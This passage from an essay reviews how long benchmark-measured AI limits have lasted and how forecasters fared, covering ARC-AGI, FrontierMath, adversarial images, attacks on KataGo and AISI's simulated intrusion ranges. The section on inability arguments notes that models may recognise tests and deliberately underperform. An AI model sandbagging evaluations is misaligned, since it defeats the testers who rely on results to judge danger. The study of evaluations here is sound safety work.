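5. Have people do a sample of the tasks, to make sure that the tasks are possible and that the judges would accept a correct answer.
6. Fix the marking rules in advance, and do not tell the judges which model produced which picture.

She should also vary the number of details in the prompts. Suppose the old model starts to fail at three details and the new one at eight. A test with four details would suggest that the limit had gone, while a test with ten would suggest that nothing had changed. Plotting accuracy against the number of details would show how far the limit had moved. If the new model did much better on the published prompts than on fresh ones with the same number of details, contamination would be the likely reason.

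Researchers cannot always run the old model again. OpenAI published GPT-2, so anyone can still try Marcus's prompts about trophies and cookies on it as often as they like. But it never published GPT-3's parameters, and in January 2024 it shut down the versions that Marcus, Davis and Alexander had used. Nobody outside the company can now find out how often those versions would have got the frog prompt right.

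## How long measured limits have lasted

Some organisations give the same test to each new model and publish the scores. One can use these scores to estimate how long a limit lasted, counting from the test's launch to the first high score. The estimate is less reliable the more the test changes during that time, and researchers often correct the questions or change the conditions.

### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

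In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second (for example, "fill every closed shape with yellow"). The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that now runs the tests, wants tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

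Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In 2024 the best competition entry reached 55.5 per cent, and that December a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent by using a great deal of computation. Later models have come close to full marks.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, or use a rule that changes with the context, because models had trouble with such puzzles. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two tries. At launch, ordinary language models scored zero, and models that reason at length scored a few per cent.

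The best entry in the 2025 competition, which restricted how much computation entrants could use, got 24 per cent. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, without that restriction, got 54 per cent. In February 2026, eleven months after the test's launch, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think got 84.6 per cent. The competition results alone would have made the limit look much firmer than it was.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out what each control does and what counts as winning. Earlier versions gave the solver all the information at once, whereas these games require it to explore, remember and plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, described it as the only general benchmark of this kind that models had not yet saturated.

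A player's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize squares the ratio, so a machine that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. Very low scores therefore partly reflect wasted moves. These are results with the same harness, which is the software that passes a model the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves:

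| Date | Model | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

Many people saw a more impressive figure for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9 per cent. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, news reports (including TNW's own) set this beside the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several settings of how much the model reasons:

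| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the results, and the worst result was 34 points above the best one with the standard harness. Astra could evidently work out the games, but it lost track of what it had worked out when it had to rely on its own notes. Whether the limit was Astra's own depends on what counts as part of the machine, as with Rogozhin's machine and its tape.

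OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software kept its reasoning and compressed its history. TNW also mentions a harness by the chip company Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. So changing the software had already removed part of the limit seen in the summer's models by the time Astra came out.

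ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they solved. But with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. The human players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

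In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor had scored 100 per cent and that ARC Prize had confirmed the score. The article does not name the harness, so the score cannot be added to the series that ends at 62.7 per cent.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is hard to guess and that a program can check. The problems looked hard for language models partly because there was so little to learn from. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that only a dozen or so papers might be relevant to the hardest of the earlier problems.

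When Epoch's Tier 4 problems were launched, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and it later solved the one problem that no model had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers.

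Errors in a test can create an apparent limit, as the unsolvable river crossings did, but they cannot explain this rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would be about 9 per cent on the solvable problems, far below 97.6 per cent.

Small differences between models' scores are less reliable. TNW cites a comparison of saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement, in which the FrontierMath score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8 per cent to 78 per cent and then to 83 per cent.

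| Test | Score at launch | Later score | Months | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | A few per cent (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 | Computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 5 | Nothing in the harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | No score | 99.9% (September 2026) | – | The harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 | The problems |

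### Pictures and Go positions chosen to fool a machine

Other limits have lasted much longer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. To make the best-known one, in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 58 per cent confidence. After they changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

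Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the way a unit adds up its inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number can vary from 0 to 1 and each weight has a size of 0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.01 shifts the total by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the numbers with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. All the changes then shift the total in the same direction, by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. A deep network is more complicated than one sum, but they argued that it behaves enough like one for the attack to work.

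Progress has been slow even on a simplified version of the problem. In the usual test, networks sort very small pictures into ten classes, and the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. With a method from 2017, networks classified about 44 per cent of the altered pictures correctly. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 per cent using far more computation, while their network classified about 94 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. In February 2025 Javier Rando and colleagues reviewed a decade of this research and judged that even such simple problems remained unsolved.

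A similar weakness appeared in Go, where programs have played better than any person since 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program like KataGo.

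KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In a paper presented in 2025, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with a transformer. Some of the old attacks stopped working, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of their games against the version trained on ring positions, 81 per cent against the one trained repeatedly against new attackers, and 78 per cent against the transformer. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

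The limit had therefore moved a little, from one set of positions to similar ones. The transformer result is also evidence against the old network's architecture being the cause. All of the programs still learned mainly by playing against themselves, and a program that never plays a ring-building opponent gets little practice at dealing with one.

### False answers and unreliable work

Language models still hallucinate. The company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of replying that it did not know. TNW reports that this rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's previous model to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

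The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so Astra's 51 per cent does not mean that half of all its answers are false. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 92 per cent means that it gives about 37 false answers and says "I don't know" about three times. At 51 per cent, it gives about 20 false answers. The limit shrank considerably in one generation, but it remains, because the model still guesses wrongly on about half of what it doesn't know.

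Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on OpenAI's own test. The figure in the announcement changed to 2 per cent on the day of the launch and later changed back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the accompanying documentation did not even give the number of questions. Nobody can say how 4.2 per cent relates to 51 per cent without knowing what the questions were.

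A further limit concerns the length of the jobs that a model can finish. METR, an American research organisation, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over the same ones. It then fits a curve for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon. To find the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, one sets P to 0.8, which gives t = h ÷ 4^(1/β). These are METR's 2025 figures for two of Anthropic's models:

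| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |

In nine months the 50 per cent horizon became almost five times as long, while the 80 per cent horizon less than doubled. Opus 4.5's improvement came mostly from finishing very long tasks some of the time. This roughly agrees with Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in February 2026 that models could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

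Even 80 per cent is a lenient standard of reliability, since errors add up over a series of tasks. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This figure is not a reliable estimate, because METR has too few short tasks to measure such rare failures, but it suggests that a model with a long 50 per cent horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

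Both horizons have grown since then. In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. The same month the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months. This limit keeps moving to longer tasks, but at each length a model that sometimes completes a task still may not do so consistently.

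A newer figure has the same ambiguity. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it always got the other questions wrong, to 92.5 per cent, if it got each of them right four times out of five. In the first case a user could learn which questions to avoid, but in the second any answer might be wrong.

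All these lasting limits involve rare failures that an average score does not show. An attacker searches for the picture or position on which the machine fails, and a user who needs twenty correct steps in a row will run into such failures without looking for them.

Calling a failure fundamental has not reliably predicted whether it will last. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorted the known failures of language models into fundamental ones, ones confined to particular fields, and ones where small changes in wording alter the answer. It classed difficulty inferring a rule from a few examples as fundamental, and attributed it to the models' architecture and training. In February 2026, the month the survey appeared, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which tests the ability to infer rules from a few examples.

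They were more accurate about sensitivity to wording. GPT-3 mostly failed tests in which a model must work out what a character in a story wrongly believes, such as predicting where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, passed many of the standard versions but often failed when researchers changed a detail. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that methods for removing a bias often worked in one setting, but the bias returned in another.

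### What kind of limit gets a benchmark

People build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, that someone can solve, and that a program or a judge can mark. Limits on tasks that nobody knows how to mark are missing from the record, so ARC-AGI and FrontierMath do not show that limits generally last about a year.

Limits also tend to fall faster on tasks that are easy to score. When a program can check a million answers overnight, developers can use reinforcement learning much more intensively. The problems in FrontierMath were secret, but models could practise for them on any other mathematics problem with a checkable answer. Models can't practise giving wise advice to a friend in a comparable way, because nobody can score advice in such quantities.

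Developers may train their systems to do well on even carefully made tests. *ARC-AGI-3* concluded from the earlier versions that training on enough similar puzzles can raise scores on a fixed set without a matching gain in general ability. Marcus suspected the same of the picture prompts.

Two comparisons suggest that a model can overcome one limit with little improvement on other tasks. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much on ARC-AGI-3 as GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW reports that both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, and that GPT-6 Astra did worse than Sol on scientific programming and on reasoning about long texts. When GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on ARC-AGI-3, it scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of programming work. According to TecStudio, users complained that it stopped in the middle of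 long jobs to ask strange questions and repeated steps in a loop. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

Averaging only the limits that have fallen underestimates how long limits last, because it leaves out those that still stand, including the longest-lasting ones. Machines reached a high score on ARC-AGI-2 after 11 months and on FrontierMath Tier 4 after 14, an average of about a year. Adding adversarial examples, which have been unsolved for about 13 years, raises the average to at least five years, and it rises further every month they remain unsolved. This second figure is no better as an estimate, because adversarial examples were chosen because they have lasted. A fair estimate would need a list of limits drawn up before anyone knew which would fall.

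### Arguing that a model is safe because it fails

How long a limit lasts matters a great deal when safety depends on it. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do some dangerous task. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues called this an inability argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To cause a certain harm, the model would have to be able to do a certain task.
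2. The model failed at the task in tests.
3. The tests brought out nearly everything the model could do in anyone's hands.
4. So the model cannot cause the harm.

The third premise is usually the weakest. OpenAI tripled a finished model's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, so a user who finds a better harness can refute the argument without changing the model. A larger budget may have the same effect.

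Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish the two, and warn that testers could miss dangerous abilities as a result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, its failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

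An inability argument can therefore fail for one fixed model, and it lasts even less time for a series of models, as AISI's hacking tests show. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker must complete 32 steps to control. In a March 2026 paper, its researchers reported that GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, completed 9.8 with the same token budget. Giving models ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59 per cent and required no skill from the person running them. The best single run reached step 22.

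At that point no model had finished the range. The next month Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying that more such models were likely to follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the ability did not depend on one company's methods.

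AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The designers strengthened the defences and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

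These runs do not show that the models could break into any company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no human defenders were watching, some Windows protections were off, and the network had no cloud services, which most companies use. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems directly from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version will test models from outside and inside the network separately. But AISI thinks a better harness, more money or human guidance could have improved the results, so the test may also have understated the models' ability in some ways.

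OpenAI's safety ratings changed almost as quickly. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that different abilities require, has two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

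That is 208 days, or just under seven months. This is the time between ratings rather than between gains in ability, since OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution and may have done so early. Even so, an argument made in February that OpenAI's models could not do what the Critical level describes would have been out of date before an annual review.

### How often to retest, and how much margin to leave

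A test can miss an ability if the model succeeds only rarely. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26 per cent, since a model with that chance would fail all ten about one time in twenty. A model with a 1 per cent chance would usually fail all ten, but someone who tried 500 times would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, which may be enough to cause harm if the task is dangerous.

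Developers therefore need to act before a model can do the dangerous task. How early depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, and how long safeguards take to install. Suppose the task takes an expert 40 hours, and the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months. The developer retests every three months and needs another three to install safeguards. In those six months the length could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the developer should start on the safeguards when its models can manage tasks of about 14 hours.

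This calculation assumes smooth progress, and hacking ability has not always grown smoothly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of models on attacks against real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. An inability argument about the Elite challenges would still have held in September, but its margin might not have covered even one more release, because results changed so much from one model to the next.

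Partial results give earlier warning than a pass or fail, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. The number of steps completed on The Last Ones was rising before a complete attack happened in April, so there was reason to expect one.

One developer's retests are also weak evidence of what others will release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises an AISI analysis that found that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks. Users can easily remove the safeguards from open models, and nobody can recall the models once they are released. AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stays about the same, though, a company that relies on attackers' lack of skill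 will have only months to strengthen its defences after a closed model first gains a new hacking ability.

OpenAI no longer claims that its best models are incapable of serious hacking. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and relies on safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests and to catch misuse. Better hacking ability does not invalidate that argument, but the safeguards need separate tests. AISI did its runs on Zero Energy with the safeguards off, so those runs did not test them.

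## How well people forecast when they judged from current machines

People who argued from the limits of 1960s machines had to wait decades to learn how accurate their forecasts were, while a developer who argues from a current model's failures can test the next model within months. In the best-known early case, it is still unclear whether anyone made a forecast.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

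In a talk in November 1957, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A program they wrote with Cliff Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In his 1965 paper for RAND, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and mocked Simon and Newell's forecast by adding that the world championship was only two years away.

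In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Mac Hack won. A bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery reported the result under a headline that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus complained in print that he had never said a computer could not play chess. Simon replied that people attacked in Dreyfus's "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to retaliate.

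The sentence is in the present tense, and it was roughly true of the programs of 1965. But Dreyfus used it as evidence that AI had stalled for a lasting reason. He thought that good players notice the promising part of the board without checking alternatives one by one, and that programs could not do this. A reader could fairly conclude that the next program would play badly too. His record on chess depends on which claim one scores:

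| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| No program plays amateur chess in 1965 | Roughly right |
| Programs that search through moves will not soon play amateur chess (implied) | Wrong by 1967 |
| No computer will be world champion by 1967 | Right, with thirty years to spare |

Mac Hack still chose its moves by searching, so search itself did not cause the earlier programs' weakness at amateur level. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also searched, but on vastly faster hardware.

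### Optimists who set dates

People who discounted the limits of existing machines did no better with dates:

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer finds and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Debatable, but a program settled an open question in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996 |
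| Simon in 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Still not true in late 2026 |
| Marvin Minsky in 1967: within a generation, the problem of creating AI is largely solved | The 1990s | Not solved by then |

Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but it took forty years instead of the ten they expected, so the forecast succeeded only if its timing is ignored.

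Optimists have continued to predict advances too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but it was not writing that much across the industry by then.

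### The Lighthill report

The most influential pessimist about AI in the 1970s was James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI research, asked him for an outside opinion and published it in 1973. He found that programs did well on small, tidy problems but failed when researchers tried to extend them. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.

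A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking six moves ahead, three by each side, means examining about 1.8 billion sequences (35^6). A computer a thousand times faster could look less than two moves further, because 35^2 is already more than a thousand. Lighthill reported that after 25 years of work the best programs played like county club amateurs, and that masters beat them easily.

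This was a sound account of the methods of the day, but it left out some ways programmers could limit the problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that researchers had known about the explosion from the start. In chess, a program can stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. In the best case, this cuts the 1.8 billion sequences to about 86,000 without changing the program's choice.

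Lighthill's argument also gives little reason to expect a trained network to have the same trouble, since it can recognise a face without searching through possibilities. Yet in a televised debate in 1973, he defended the much broader claim that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. British funding for AI fell sharply after his report, which probably slowed the research whose progress he had doubted.

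### The 2022 tournament

Dreyfus, Simon and Lighthill are famous partly because of how their forecasts turned out. Forecasting tournaments give better evidence, because many people put probabilities on the same dated questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores one such tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

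By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened with AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
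| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to get all four wrong, which makes the errors closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

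The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. For instance, the superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. Expecting the future to resemble the present therefore worked well over the tournament as a whole, but poorly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

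The forecasters erred in the direction one would expect if they had reasoned from the failures of current machines. But none of this shows that they did, because people who extended a past trend, and were then surprised when progress sped up, would have made the same errors.

### Expert panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating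 progress.

A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three different problems, which makes the jump look smaller. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The experts' forecast for 2026 will still count as too low, because the question was about the best score by any model.

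The panel was also too cautious about METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which was 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

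Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would take a doubling about every seven months. In May, the AI Security Institute estimated a doubling every four months, which would give more than six hours. The experts seem to have expected growth to slow.

Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he also underestimated AI progress. Early in 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 40 per cent a year before that.

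Todd scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. He found superforecasters and the public the most pessimistic, experts somewhat less so, and the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to score, and he has some stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He does report that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

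People who already expected fast progress forecast benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey about that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
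| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff, who are known for forecasting very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did worst on questions where they had expected too much.

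Other counts do not find that people underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared experts' predicted dates for 32 milestones with what happened and judged them "just right" overall, while admitting that it is hard to say when a machine first achieved something. But in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's model seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the proof.

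Some groups have been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most published predictions about that year had overestimated AI. It points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a crowd forecast of 90 per cent for the picture bet, which no model won in 2023. A single miss is not surprising, since one in ten forecasts at 90 per cent should fail.

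The direction of the error therefore depends partly on which forecasters are counted. In these years, expert panels answering questions set by others mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while people who chose to publish their own predictions often expected faster progress.

### Famous predictions and one sceptic's record

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five famous predictions about AI, including the plan for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They separated predictions of dates from other kinds, such as claims that a particular plan would work or that machines could never do something, because each kind needs different evidence. They credited Hubert Dreyfus with insight into the programs of his time. The Dartmouth organisers were among the best experts of the time, but they were far too optimistic in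 expecting significant progress in a single summer.

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and the old predictions that had already failed looked much like the recent ones. If people say "about twenty years" in both the 1960s and the 2000s, their answers can't depend much on what machines can do at the time.

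In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu examined the predictions of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. He asked ChatGPT for a list of them, read the posts it linked to, and removed predictions that nobody could ever show to be false or that were bound to come true.

Zitron's claims about capability did badly. In 2024 he argued that language models would not get any better at avoiding false answers, so AI had more or less reached its limit. Models have since become much more capable, and they give false answers less often, though they still give some. The forum commenter simianwords quotes another of his claims from that year, that generative AI is "inherently limited by its architecture" and that transformers showed no sign of being able to do significantly more. Developers then trained transformers to reason at length, and these models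 could do significantly more. Zitron's claim was about a design, but he had no proof or tested cause to support it.

His claims about business did badly too. He called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025. He said someone at Google should be fired for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini model, which later reached 750 million. But these claims do not test whether the current limits of machines will last, because a company can lose money on an excellent model or grow while its models stay the same. As Luu points out, the collapse of an AI company would not undo what its models can already do, so a future crash would not make his claims about capability right.

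Zitron's score depends on who does the scoring. A Reddit user counted it as a failed prediction when OpenAI did not collapse within two years. Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu excluded this prediction because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves Zitron with one fewer correct prediction. Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron and expects his own post to contain errors, so a second scorer would be useful. Even a perfect audit would cover only one sceptic, whom Luu chose because he is famous.

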